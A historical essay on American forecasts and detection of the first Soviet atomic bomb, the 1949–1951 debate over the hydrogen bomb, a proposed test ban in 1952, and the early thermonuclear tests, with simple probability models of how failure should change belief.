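The CIA's analysts erred mainly by underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. They trusted pre-war geological surveys that showed too little ore for a large programme, and did not know that by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals. They did have other evidence suggesting a large programme. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. Henry Lowenhaupt, in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, recalls that his section of American intelligence had been waiting for such a lead. Very pure calcium can separate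 uranium metal from its ore, and nobody had any other use for so much of it. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year.

Analysts calculated from the calcium shipments that the Soviets could be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. A June 1947 report acknowledged that the shipments appeared to indicate two plutonium-producing reactors, but argued that the known uranium reserves could not support a project of that size and concluded that the programme must be going badly. The shipments should instead have prompted a higher estimate of the reserves. The report's worst case, which assumed that the Soviets would progress as fast as the Americans had, gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, only four months after the first Soviet test.

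That worst case also shows the problem with using the Manhattan Project as a timetable for the Soviet bomb. The Americans had spent time finding out which methods worked, and a programme with Fuchs's information could skip some of that work. Steury adds that the Soviets had the help of German scientists and the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb could be made to work. He also finds that the CIA's estimating office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

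### Could anyone detect a distant test?

The forecasts were poor, but the Americans could still try to detect the first Soviet test. Lewis Strauss, a banker, had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the Manhattan Project's work. In April 1947 he asked what the armed forces were doing to detect a test, and the answer was nothing. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, did not believe this at first and told Strauss, "Hell! We must be doing it!" That September the Army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, gave the task to the Air Force.

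Detecting a rival's test from outside its territory was also unproven. Intelligence officials thought they might detect an explosion by the shaking of the ground, its sound, or the radioactive debris it left in the air. Oppenheimer doubted the debris method because he expected a bomb that exploded high above the ground to leave particles too few and too small to collect a thousand miles away. In December 1947 a panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" that adequate techniques and instruments existed or could exist.

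Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist at a small Boston instrument company called Tracerlab, disagreed. In March 1948 he calculated that the vaporized bomb would condense into particles large enough to collect. Soon afterward, the Air Force tried out detection methods during Sandstone, a series of three American bomb tests in the Pacific. The seismic and acoustic instruments did poorly, but aircraft caught debris thousands of miles away, including tiny metal spheres, so a test settled this question too.

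In this method, an aircraft carries a sheet of filter paper, and technicians on the ground then measure the exposed paper's radioactive decays per minute. A high count alone doesn't show that fission occurred, since volcanoes and ordinary changes in background radioactivity can also cause one. Chemists therefore dissolve the paper and separate out elements such as barium, cerium and zirconium. If they find short-lived radioactive forms of these elements, fission has taken place recently.

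The same atoms give a date. Each radioactive isotope decays at its own fixed rate, so the proportions between them change in a predictable way. If two isotopes start out in the ratio *R*₀ and decay at rates λ₁ and λ₂, and the ratio is now *R*, then the time since the fission is

*t* = ln(*R*₀/*R*) / (λ₁ − λ₂).

Barium-140, for instance, loses half its atoms in about 13 days, and cerium-144 in about 285. If the ratio of barium to cerium has fallen to half its original value, *R*₀, the debris is about 13 days old. Tracerlab's staff called the results "radioactive birthdays". The calculation doesn't depend on how much debris the filter caught, but it requires *R*₀, which laboratories can measure in material they have irradiated themselves. The method also helps distinguish a bomb from a reactor accident. An explosion creates all its fission products at once, so every pair of isotopes gives the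 same age, whereas a reactor makes them over weeks or months, so its debris gives a spread of ages.

### Alert 112

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan, at seven in the morning on 29 August 1949. Five days later an American weather aircraft flew its usual route from Japan to Alaska. One of its filters, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave a radioactivity reading of 85 counts a minute. The threshold for an alert was 50, according to Doyle Northrup and Donald Rock's account in the CIA's internal journal. It had been 100 until 1 August, so a month earlier this filter would not have triggered an alert, although another from the same flight, which gave 153, would have.

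The system had produced 111 alerts before this one, all with natural causes. A chart left over from Friday's intelligence briefing at the analysis centre in Washington still listed 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet test. Anyone who trusted the chart and the system's record would have expected alert 112 to be another false alarm.

Early on 7 September, chemists found fission products in the first samples, which pointed to a bomb or a reactor accident. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, still listed volcanic activity and gases from the American plutonium works at Hanford as possible explanations, alongside an atomic explosion in Asia. The Air Force sent every aircraft it could. By Northrup and Rock's count, 92 special flights had collected more than 500 radioactive samples by 16 September.

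By 9 September the radioactive air had crossed North America and was heading for Britain. Carroll Wilson, the commission's general manager, telephoned the British representative in Washington to ask that Britain sample it, although the request might have broken the American law on atomic secrets. Without the call, the British might have missed the debris, because their next routine flight was due on 14 September.

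The Navy was collecting rain, which Friedman and his colleagues on the project had found to concentrate fallout. They had put up clean aluminium roofs in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska, that drained into tanks. Their network cost $80,000, while the Air Force wanted $32 million for its flights. The rain at Kodiak gave far stronger samples than the aircraft filters the Air Force sent them, strong enough for the chemists to separate some of the bomb's plutonium. Later analysis of that plutonium indicated that it came from an explosion, not a reactor accident.

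The laboratories agreed that fission had taken place, but estimates of the date varied in precision. The Navy concluded only that the fission had probably occurred no earlier than 24 August. Meteorologists traced the air back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. Tracerlab's estimate, midnight Greenwich time at the start of 29 August, was off by an hour. Its chemists also found signs of ordinary uranium along with the plutonium, which suggested that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a uranium shell, like the Nagasaki bomb.

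The detection programme nearly lost its funding while this analysis was under way. The defence research board had been sceptical of the programme for more than a year. A review panel recommended cutting the programme's budget below what it had already committed, and by 16 September the board had ordered a halt to further spending. Air Force officials had to persuade the board's chairman to withdraw the order.

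### Who would believe it

William Webster, the Defense Department's deputy for atomic matters, saw early that the chemical evidence might not convince everyone. According to the Department of Energy's *Research*, from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, he worried that the conclusion would depend on a sophisticated reading of indirect evidence, and that some people would find the early date of the Soviet bomb hard to accept. He proposed a panel of eminent scientists. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, chaired it, and Oppenheimer was a member.

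The panel met on 19 September and questioned the scientists who had done the work. Hundreds of samples from across the northern hemisphere matched in composition and age, which pointed to a single large fission reaction. The panel unanimously concluded that the evidence was "consistent with" the explosion of an atomic bomb. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, was on holiday and had seen none of the data. He accepted the finding because Oppenheimer and another physicist he trusted did.

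Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, was harder to convince. When Webster told him that 95% of the experts accepted that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, he sided with the other 5%. On 20 September Truman was still not certain that the Russians had the bomb. He also had reason to delay an announcement, because Britain had just devalued the pound and the United Nations General Assembly was meeting in New York. But about three hundred people knew by then, and the commissioners feared a leak.

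On 23 September Truman (1949) announced the explosion to the public in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R*. He may have said "explosion" rather than "weapon" because he still had doubts. He did not explain how the government knew. Analysts later rechecked their acoustic records and found weak signals at two stations, which provided physical confirmation that the test took place at Semipalatinsk and put its yield at about 20 kilotons.

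The announcement probably stunned the Soviet leaders. They had wanted to keep the test secret so that the Americans would not have a reason to speed up their own programme, and they did not know that the Americans could detect it. Even after the announcement, they did not admit to a test, and they tried to give the impression that they had had the bomb since 1947. The Americans had been able to learn the result of the test without entering Soviet territory or trusting Soviet officials, because a bomb fired in the open air sends debris across borders. Soviet spies in the British Embassy in Washington later found out how the Americans had done it.

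The United States could still only guess at the size of the Soviet stockpile. In October 1949 the Air Force was already estimating how Soviet bombers might reach American targets. According to Burr, these estimates bore little relation to the real situation, since the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

### From a date to a new weapon

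The test ended the argument about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb, but not the question of blame. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee in October that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the estimate of mid-1953. York thinks the test shocked officials partly because they had forgotten or never heard the scientists' original forecast, and partly because they thought the Soviet Union was technologically backward. When McMahon's committee first heard the news, there was vague talk of military reprisals. Burr argues that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

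Most of the responses that American officials proposed were expansions of existing work, such as producing more uranium, reactors and bombs. Strauss instead proposed developing the hydrogen bomb. In a memorandum to his fellow commissioners, dictated on 30 September, he argued that the United States had held an absolute advantage until the announcement and now held only a relative one, which would shrink. He wrote that it needed a "quantum jump" to regain an absolute advantage.

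The day before, General James McCormack, who oversaw the commission's weapons work, had told McMahon's committee that such a bomb might have the force of a million tons of TNT but would probably have to travel by ship or train, because it hardly seemed possible to fit one in an aircraft. He also said that nobody yet knew how to produce the temperatures and pressures needed to set it off, even with an atomic bomb as the trigger.

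## 1949–1951: the hydrogen bomb as an open question

Strauss wanted to regain the American lead with a weapon that nobody knew how to build. Physicists had been considering it since early 1942, when Fermi and Teller discussed over lunch whether an atomic bomb could set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium cost cents a gram, and it seemed that adding more would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted.

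The physicists realized early that they could not settle the question on paper. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) recounts that in October 1945 Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor as director of Los Alamos, told his staff that "feasible" was a weasel word, because it covered everything from a laboratory experiment to a finished bomb. He said that only building something would finally show whether it was feasible. In April 1946, participants at a conference at the laboratory reviewed a detailed design and concluded that a hydrogen bomb would probably work, though only a test of the complete weapon could prove it. They doubted some parts of the design but expected simple changes to fix them.

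Hardly anyone followed this up over the next three years. According to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter of Fitzpatrick's *Igniting the Light Elements* (1998), the laboratory's theoretical division shrank from 35 senior staff in 1945 to eight in 1946, and fission bombs took up most of their time. Teller later counted three senior physicists, including himself, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb between 1947 and 1949, for a total of eleven months. Fermi said in 1947 that the work needed a theorist who was as able as Teller and very pessimistic about the bomb's chances.

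### The advisers' report

After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and eight of its nine members met in Washington at the end of October. Bethe described the technical problems to them. Robert Serber, a theorist from Berkeley, was already convinced that the design of the time would never work, and was pleased that he did not have to discuss it.

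In their report of 30 October, the advisers wrote that they saw no experiment short of an actual test that would add much to confidence in a given design. The project therefore "cannot be carried to the point of conviction" without building and demonstrating the essential parts of the weapon. They thought more theory would help but could not settle the question. A failed test would also be hard to interpret, because it might take many tests to find a design that worked or to establish beyond reasonable doubt that none existed.

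The advisers nevertheless put the chance of producing the weapon within five years at better than even, given an imaginative and concerted effort. They declined to give a probability for any particular design. Their forecast covered whatever a determined group of scientists would come up with, which might include designs nobody had thought of yet.

Los Alamos had made a similar case for testing the implosion bomb in 1944, but its staff could at least practise with explosives and ordinary metal. They had no comparable way to practise with fusion. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014), the only way to study fusion in even a small mass of fuel was to expose it to a full nuclear explosion. Each experiment would therefore use up an atomic bomb.

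All eight advisers opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted it to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that a bomb of unlimited power might become "a weapon of genocide", that atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack, and that American restraint would set an example. They also wrote that mankind would be better off if nobody demonstrated that such a weapon was feasible until world opinion changed. During a break in the meeting, Oppenheimer told the physicist Luis Alvarez that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb if the United States did, and would not otherwise.

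Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country that broke it would eventually have to test its bomb, and others could probably detect the test. On this argument, doubt about whether the bomb would work made a ban easier to enforce, because a government that skipped the test to avoid detection could not rely on its bomb.

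Galison and Bernstein find a disagreement here that the advisers never fully debated. Fermi and Rabi made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint, which implied that the United States would need a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets had one. The majority had said it would not need one, and Fermi and Rabi themselves wrote that atomic bombs were adequate for retaliation.

### The same odds, opposite advice

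In November, the five commissioners sent Truman their own memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). They agreed on the technical premises: the bomb had a better than even chance of working, would take at least three years to develop, and probably couldn't be definitively tested without building one. They also thought the Soviets knew the basic ideas and could probably develop the bomb in about the same time.

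They still disagreed about what to do. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the bomb at that time. Smyth argued that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controlling all weapons of mass destruction. If that failed, and the Defense Department agreed, they wanted the United States to build the bomb and announce it. Dean thought it would be a mistake to renounce a weapon they knew so little about, and he feared giving the Soviets a monopoly.

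Strauss gave Smyth three written questions. Smyth answered yes when asked whether the Soviets could build the hydrogen bomb and whether they might try. He wrote "I don't know" when asked whether the United States could safely go without it. The disagreement was about what a Soviet monopoly would mean. Whether a commissioner expected a catastrophe or thought atomic bombs were sufficient, a different estimate of the odds of success would have given no reason to change position on trying to build the bomb.

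Lee DuBridge, one of the six advisers in the majority, estimated the value of a hydrogen bomb that worked. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with a thousand times the energy destroys about a hundred times the area. But he thought thirty atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target. He also estimated that each hydrogen bomb would take material and reactor time that could produce eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he concluded that the hydrogen bomb would be only two or three times cheaper than atomic bombs per square mile destroyed.

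Senator McMahon disagreed about both the hydrogen bomb's value and its chances of working. In a letter to Truman on 21 November, he argued that destroying a thousand square miles would take 143 atomic bombs or one hydrogen bomb, and that an attacker who could do this in hours would leave the victim little chance to retaliate. He considered success "highly probable", perhaps by early 1952, and suspected the bomb's opponents of quoting lower odds and a longer schedule to make the matter seem less urgent. His evidence was that physicists had studied the idea since 1942 without finding a reason to expect failure, but this was weak evidence because so few of them had been looking.

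### Truman decides

Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Johnson favoured the bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, which left Acheson with the deciding vote. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer but was not persuaded, and asked a colleague how anyone could get "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. The military's Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman in January that a Soviet monopoly would be "intolerable". They estimated that developing one weapon to find out whether it was feasible would cost $100–200 million.

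On 31 January 1950 the three officials recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal joined the other two reluctantly. Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. He announced that he had directed the commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal had suggested the word "continue" to make clear that the work was not new.

The next day Truman learned that Fuchs, who had attended the 1946 conference on the hydrogen bomb, had spied for the Soviets. Senator Millard Tydings said publicly that Fuchs might have saved them a year or more. Oppenheimer disagreed, telling officials that if the Soviets had made any progress with what Fuchs gave them, they were "marvelous indeed". The Americans had no working design for a hydrogen bomb in 1946 that Fuchs could have passed on.

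The case nevertheless alarmed officials in Washington. Partly because of it, Truman secretly ordered preparations for producing hydrogen bombs on 10 March, before anyone knew whether it was possible to build one.

### Why calculation could not decide

Whether burning would spread through deuterium depended on the same balance of energy gained and lost as the earlier question about igniting the air. The margin had been wide for air, but for deuterium it was narrow enough that modest changes in the figures could change the answer. A 1947 Los Alamos study had concluded that the burning probably would spread. Early in 1950, new measurements put fusion rates well below the values physicists had been using. In August, further measurements put them above the old values.

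Even accurate rates would not have been enough, because the fuel would also expand, radiate and mix as it burned, and each of these processes would affect the others. Kenneth Ford, a physicist who worked on the problem, writes in *Building the H Bomb* that the design was simple in concept but "maddeningly difficult to model mathematically". The hydrogen bomb had been the first problem run on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. But the machine could store only about a thousand bits, and the physicists had to simplify the problem so much that they learned very little about how a weapon would behave.

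The first problem was igniting the deuterium, which would take some tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses more easily. Enough tritium would certainly start some burning, but making it would tie up reactors that could otherwise produce plutonium for atomic bombs. The second problem was whether the burning would then spread through the rest of the fuel, which nobody could yet calculate.

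### What calculation did achieve

In 1950 the Los Alamos mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleague Cornelius Everett worked through the ignition problem by hand. According to Time's *The Work of Many Men*, which reports Teller's account, the laboratory had already prepared the same calculation for ENIAC but feared the machine would be too slow. The hand calculations indicated that ignition would take far more tritium than the physicists had expected. Foster and Cerda Evans then led a team that ran the problem on ENIAC, and their results supported Ulam and Everett's. Most of those who studied the results concluded that there was no practical way to ignite this design, though Teller and the physicist John Wheeler did not.

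*Making Light of the Light Elements*, another chapter of Fitzpatrick's dissertation, says tritium had been an obstacle for years before the scientists recognized it. By the summer of 1950, the estimated cost of the reactors to produce it was a quarter of a billion dollars. That November Dean, by then the commission's chairman, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs.

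Ulam and Fermi also studied whether the burning would spread, and their work indicated that it would die out. Teller was deeply disappointed by Ulam's results, and Ulam heard that Teller once wept over them. In an interview for the American Institute of Physics, a colleague of Ulam's insisted that Ulam had done the calculations honestly: "He was not trying to prove propagation doesn't occur, he just didn't find any."

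Many of those involved had a stake in whether the hydrogen bomb could work. Bethe, who had agreed to help after the Korean War began, still hoped it would prove impossible. Ulam thought Oppenheimer seemed rather glad to hear of the difficulties. Strauss complained that people who had opposed the bomb on moral grounds were now finding scientific reasons against it. Teller, the bomb's strongest advocate, argued that better data might improve its prospects. Fermi replied that better data would probably confirm the difficulties.

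In August 1950, six months after Truman's announcement, Los Alamos still could not say whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible or would be worth its cost. Teller and Wheeler blamed a shortage of theorists. About a dozen were working on the bomb, and half of their effort went into preparing a test for 1951. Teller had toured universities to recruit more, but found little enthusiasm for the project among younger physicists. He had "no new ideas" when he appeared before the General Advisory Committee that autumn, according to the commission's official history. Around the end of the year, a panel chaired by Oppenheimer concluded that the country was unlikely to have a hydrogen bomb within five years.

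The calculations had not settled whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, but they had turned most specialists against the first design before any test of it. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026) reports that calculations done by hand and later by machine repeatedly showed that the design would fail.

### How slowly failure teaches

It is possible to work out how much a run of failures should lower someone's belief that a weapon is feasible. Suppose the prior probability is *p*. If the weapon is feasible, a steady effort finds it at a constant rate *r* per year, so the chance of still having nothing after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). If it isn't feasible, there will certainly be nothing. After *t* years without success, the probability that the weapon is feasible is therefore

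*p*·e^(−*rt*) / (*p*·e^(−*rt*) + 1 − *p*).

The top line is the chance that the weapon is feasible and the scientists haven't found it yet. The bottom line adds the chance that there was never anything to find. With *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.3, which fit the advisers' forecast of better than even odds within five years, the formula gives these figures:

| Years of effort | Chance of success by then | Belief if nothing has worked |
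|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

One success would immediately raise the belief that a hydrogen bomb was feasible to 1, while continued failure would take almost thirteen years to lower it to 0.05. This slow decline matches the advisers' warning that it might take many tests to show that no design would work. Opponents who hoped that failed tests would discredit the project would therefore have had to wait years.

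Failure narrows disagreement even less. Suppose an enthusiast starts at 0.9 and a sceptic at 0.3, and both accept *r* = 0.3. After five years without success, the enthusiast is at 0.67 and the sceptic at 0.09. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but the gap between them has narrowed only from 0.60 to 0.58.

People can also agree on a forecast and then draw opposite conclusions from the same failure. Two people could both put the chance of success within five years at 50%, one because she is 90% sure that the bomb is feasible but expects slow progress (*r* = 0.16), and the other because he thinks it only 55% likely to be feasible but expects to find out quickly (*r* = 0.48). After five years without success, the first would still put feasibility at 80%, while the second would have dropped to 10%. The advisers' report gave only a single figure for five years, so we can't tell from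 it which of these views they held, or whether they all held the same one.

The formula also shows why the majority did not want a demonstration. If Soviet scientists had started with the same *p* and *r*, their chance of success within five years would have been 0.54. Learning at the outset that an American bomb worked would have raised that chance to 0.78, even if they knew nothing about the design.

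The formula counts a year of effort only as a success or a failure, so it leaves out much of what happened in 1950. One year without success should have lowered the chance of success over the next five years only from 0.54 to 0.49. The advisers' estimate fell much further, from better than even to unlikely. The calculations probably explain most of the difference, though Strauss would have attributed it to Oppenheimer's wishes.

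A hydrogen bomb could be feasible even if the first design was not. Suppose the first design had a 40% chance of working, and there was an independent 50% chance that some undiscovered design would work. The chance that at least one would work is then 70%, and proving the first design hopeless lowers it only to 50%. At the end of 1950 there was good evidence against one design but very little about designs nobody had thought of, so the case for pessimism about hydrogen bombs in general was weaker than it looked.

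### A new idea, then a test

Early in 1951 Ulam took an idea for a new design to Teller, who combined it with his own work, and they issued a secret report on 9 March. Earlier designs used an atomic bomb to heat the fusion fuel. Ulam and Teller proposed using it to compress the fuel as well. By 4 April Teller had designed a new type of bomb on paper. It did not need the tritium that had made the old design expensive, and physicists could calculate its behaviour with more confidence.

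Meanwhile, Los Alamos was preparing the test that it had planned before anyone had this idea. In March 1950 Bradbury had called the plan a gamble. To save time, the laboratory would fire a nuclear device without first doing extensive model tests and detailed calculations, and he warned that the risk of failure would be higher than usual. The device, known as George, was part of the Greenhouse test series at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll. It used a large atomic explosion to ignite a small amount of fusion fuel. A useful weapon would have to ignite a large amount with a small explosion.

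The George device exploded on 9 May 1951, and its fusion fuel burned. Ernest Lawrence, the director of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, had bet a worried Teller five dollars that it would, and Teller was delighted to pay.

The test was the first to show that a bomb could start a fusion reaction. It did not demonstrate a hydrogen bomb or try out the new design, and the General Advisory Committee had said beforehand that even a success would not resolve the decisive uncertainties about the first design. But it removed the fear that some unforeseen effect would prevent ignition altogether, and Teller said its success gave the scientists confidence to go further.

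In June the commission brought its advisers and the weapon scientists together at Princeton to review the programme. Oppenheimer hosted, and Bethe, Fermi, von Neumann and Wheeler attended. Teller was not on the list of speakers but insisted on presenting the new idea. In an interview many years later he claimed he had changed the advisory committee's recommendation in twenty minutes. Fitzpatrick, following the historian Richard Rhodes, notes that nobody else remembered the meeting as so dramatic, and finds no evidence that the committee had been planning to reject the idea. Teller himself reported that Oppenheimer "warmly supported" it. By the autumn the committee thought the new approach could well lead to a test within a year.

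Nobody at Princeton repeated the moral objections of 1949, which is harder to explain than the change in technical opinion. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had opposed the bomb while believing that it would probably work. If they thought it was a weapon of genocide, better odds of success should have made them more worried. At a 1954 hearing about his loyalty, Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you succeed. That would mean the quality of the idea had overcome his objections, but he was speaking three years after the Princeton meeting, to a board that was examining his opposition to the bomb.

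Bethe's reasons were clearer, since he had said all along that he would work on the bomb if the Soviets might otherwise get it first. A practical design raised that risk, because Soviet scientists might find it too. The majority in 1949 had hoped that if the United States held back, nobody would build the weapon for a long time, which was much more plausible while the only known design seemed unworkable.

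Scientists had also changed their minds about the bomb before without any technical news. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported research on it during the war but opposed it in September 1945. By early 1947 Fermi was urging the work again and Oppenheimer uneasily went along, but both turned against it in October 1949. Galison and Bernstein link these shifts mainly to the bombing of Hiroshima, the collapse of talks on international control and the first Soviet test. By June 1951 American troops had been fighting in Korea for almost a year, and the war had already drawn some of the bomb's opponents back to weapons work. The new idea and the George test therefore explain why the scientists now expected a hydrogen bomb to work, but only partly explain why they were willing to build one. They did not fire a full device until November 1952.

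## 1952–1955: the proposal not to test, and the tests that followed

The United States planned its first full test of a hydrogen bomb for 1 November 1952. In April 1952 the State Department appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, which later argued for postponing the test. Oppenheimer chaired the panel, and its other leading member was Vannevar Bush, who had headed the review of the evidence for the first Soviet atomic bomb. McGeorge Bundy, who taught government at Harvard, became its secretary.

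American disarmament proposals at the time began with inspection, in which countries would disclose their forces and let others verify the figures. The Soviet Union had repeatedly rejected such international control. Bush looked for an agreement that would not require access to Soviet territory. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), he suggested on 6 May that each government promise the other not to test a hydrogen bomb. The United States would then find out whether the Soviets kept their word. He offered the idea only as an illustration, but he later took the case for a ban to Secretary of State Acheson in person.

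### An agreement without inspectors

Bush's case depended on two facts about hydrogen bombs. First, nobody could rely on one without a full test. The General Advisory Committee had written this in 1949, and *The Thermonuclear Weapon Test Program*, an Atomic Energy Commission staff paper from December 1952, stated that no model would be acceptable as a weapon without a successful full-scale test. Second, nobody could hide such a test. American aircraft had collected debris from a 20-kiloton Soviet bomb in 1949, and a hydrogen bomb might be hundreds of times more powerful.

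A promise not to test would need no inspectors. Bush called such an agreement "self-policing" in 1954 testimony that Hirsch and Mathews (1990) quote in *The H-Bomb*. A violation would not leave the United States helpless, since it could run its own test and already had a large stock of atomic bombs.

The annex that Fermi and Rabi wrote to the advisers' report in 1949 already contained most of this reasoning. But they had proposed a pledge not to develop the bomb, which would have forbidden years of laboratory work that no outsider could see, while Bush wanted to forbid only the test, which outsiders could detect. Bundy, in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books, judged that one more discussion in 1949 might have led from their proposal to Bush's, but no such discussion took place. Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, and they did not press the idea themselves.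 Bundy thought Oppenheimer understood it, but Oppenheimer warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan less binding than the existing American one would cause too much dissent to win approval in time.

The panel's written report, finished around the beginning of September 1952, added several reasons for waiting. A successful test would prove to Soviet scientists that such a bomb was possible and give their government an urgent reason to match it. Soviet scientists might also learn something about the design from the debris. The Soviet Union stood to gain more from the hydrogen bomb than the United States did, because it had less fissile material, which the new weapon would use more efficiently, and because the Western allies had more targets worth a hydrogen bomb. Above all, postponing the test, unlike conducting it, was a decision the United States could reverse at any time.

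### The case against

Guests at the panel's June meeting disagreed about whether American restraint would make any difference. They are anonymous in the minutes, which Bundy (1952) enclosed with his *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*. A specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason for delay, because he thought the Soviets would develop the weapon in any case. A scientist replied that an American success would greatly stimulate the Soviet programme. He was not sure the Soviets would go ahead otherwise, since a hydrogen bomb might be less useful for deciding a war than for causing horror.

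Soviet records support the specialist on this point. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov 1996) reports that the Soviet government ordered work on two thermonuclear devices on 26 February 1950, so the programme was more than two years old when the panel met. The records also give the scientist some support. Within four days of Truman's announcement that January, Soviet officials discussed how to speed up work on one of the devices, which suggests that they were following what the Americans did.

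Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, made the main case to Acheson against the panel's proposal. He argued that a ban on testing would not stop laboratories from working. He expected the Soviets to use the pause to catch up and then test as soon as they were ready.

How much this would matter depends on how quickly the other side could respond. Suppose a country breaks the ban and needs *L* months after its first test to produce usable bombs. Its rival detects the test, takes *P* months to carry out its own, and then also needs *L* months. The violator has usable bombs after *L* months and the rival after *P* + *L*, so the violator's monopoly lasts *P* months.

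In the autumn of 1952 the American device was nearly ready to fire. *P* would have been a few months at most if the United States had kept it ready, but might have been closer to the 33 months between Truman's decision and the first test if it had dismantled the programme. Doing the same laboratory work that Nitze feared from the Soviets would thus have protected the United States.

The ban would have looked much worse to the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists were years from a comparable device, so the United States could have broken the agreement and then held a long monopoly. The panel's scientific guests thought the Soviets would be more afraid than the Americans of joining any arms control system that was not "iron-clad", and would want more verification. If they were right, a ban without inspectors might have failed because it offered the Soviet Union too little protection.

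Nitze also doubted that remote detection would always work, and he expected the Soviets to refuse inspectors if it stopped working. Later events partly bore him out. According to Hirsch and Mathews, Teller observed that the information Americans got about Soviet designs from debris "dried up completely" once testing moved underground. But the first trial of a multi-megaton bomb would have been far harder to hide underground than a small explosion.

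His last argument was that a lead in hydrogen bombs might frighten the Soviets into accepting disarmament. The United States gained a lead, but no disarmament agreement followed from it.

Other objections had little to do with whether the ban would work. John Ferguson, one of Nitze's colleagues, pointed out at the May meeting that the United States had been insisting that disarmament was impossible without inspection. If it now proposed a ban without inspection, many people would conclude that inspection was not essential. Nitze also told the panel that no system of disclosure and verification could take effect without an armistice in Korea, although a ban that required neither disclosure nor verification might have been easier to begin during the war.

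### How the proposal died

Bush also objected to the timing. The test would take place three days before a presidential election in which Truman was not a candidate, and Bush thought it wrong to leave the next president a more dangerous world he had no part in choosing.

Acheson would not try to change a plan that had so much technical success and political support. By 1952 the proposal had almost no allies in Washington, because many opponents of the hydrogen bomb had left office or changed their minds. In October, Acheson and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett dismissed the proposal at a National Security Council meeting, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Nobody showed the panel's request to Truman, who would almost certainly have refused it.

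Truman let it be known that he would not mind a short delay past the election if someone found a technical reason for one. Eugene Zuckert, an atomic energy commissioner, travelled to Eniwetok to look for such a reason. The weather favoured keeping to the schedule, and the test went ahead on the planned day.

### Mike

Over the next three years, four tests settled different parts of the question the advisers had left open in 1949. Yields are in megatons.

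| Test | Date | Expected yield | Actual yield | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike (US) | 1 November 1952 | About 5 | About 10 | A fission bomb can set off a very large fusion explosion |
| Sloika (USSR) | 12 August 1953 | — | 0.4 | The Soviets could build a bomb with a substantial fusion reaction, small enough for an aircraft |
| Bravo (US) | 1 March 1954 | 5 to 6 | 15 | The American design works with solid fuel and can be made light enough for an aircraft |
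| RDS-37 (USSR) | 22 November 1955 | Half of full power, by choice | 1.6 | The Soviets had a two-stage bomb |

The planners of the first test were not certain it would succeed. *Approval for Operation Ivy*, a draft memorandum to a committee of the National Security Council, states the operation's aim as producing, "if possible", a full-scale thermonuclear reaction. The device, code-named Mike, used Ulam and Teller's 1951 design, with an atomic bomb as the first stage and the fusion fuel in a separate second stage. The fuel was liquid deuterium, which needed so much refrigeration that the whole apparatus weighed about 80 tons.

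Mike exploded with twice the expected force. A few days later, officials briefed the president-elect, Dwight Eisenhower, at a golf club in Georgia. The commission reported to him that the island used for the test was "missing".

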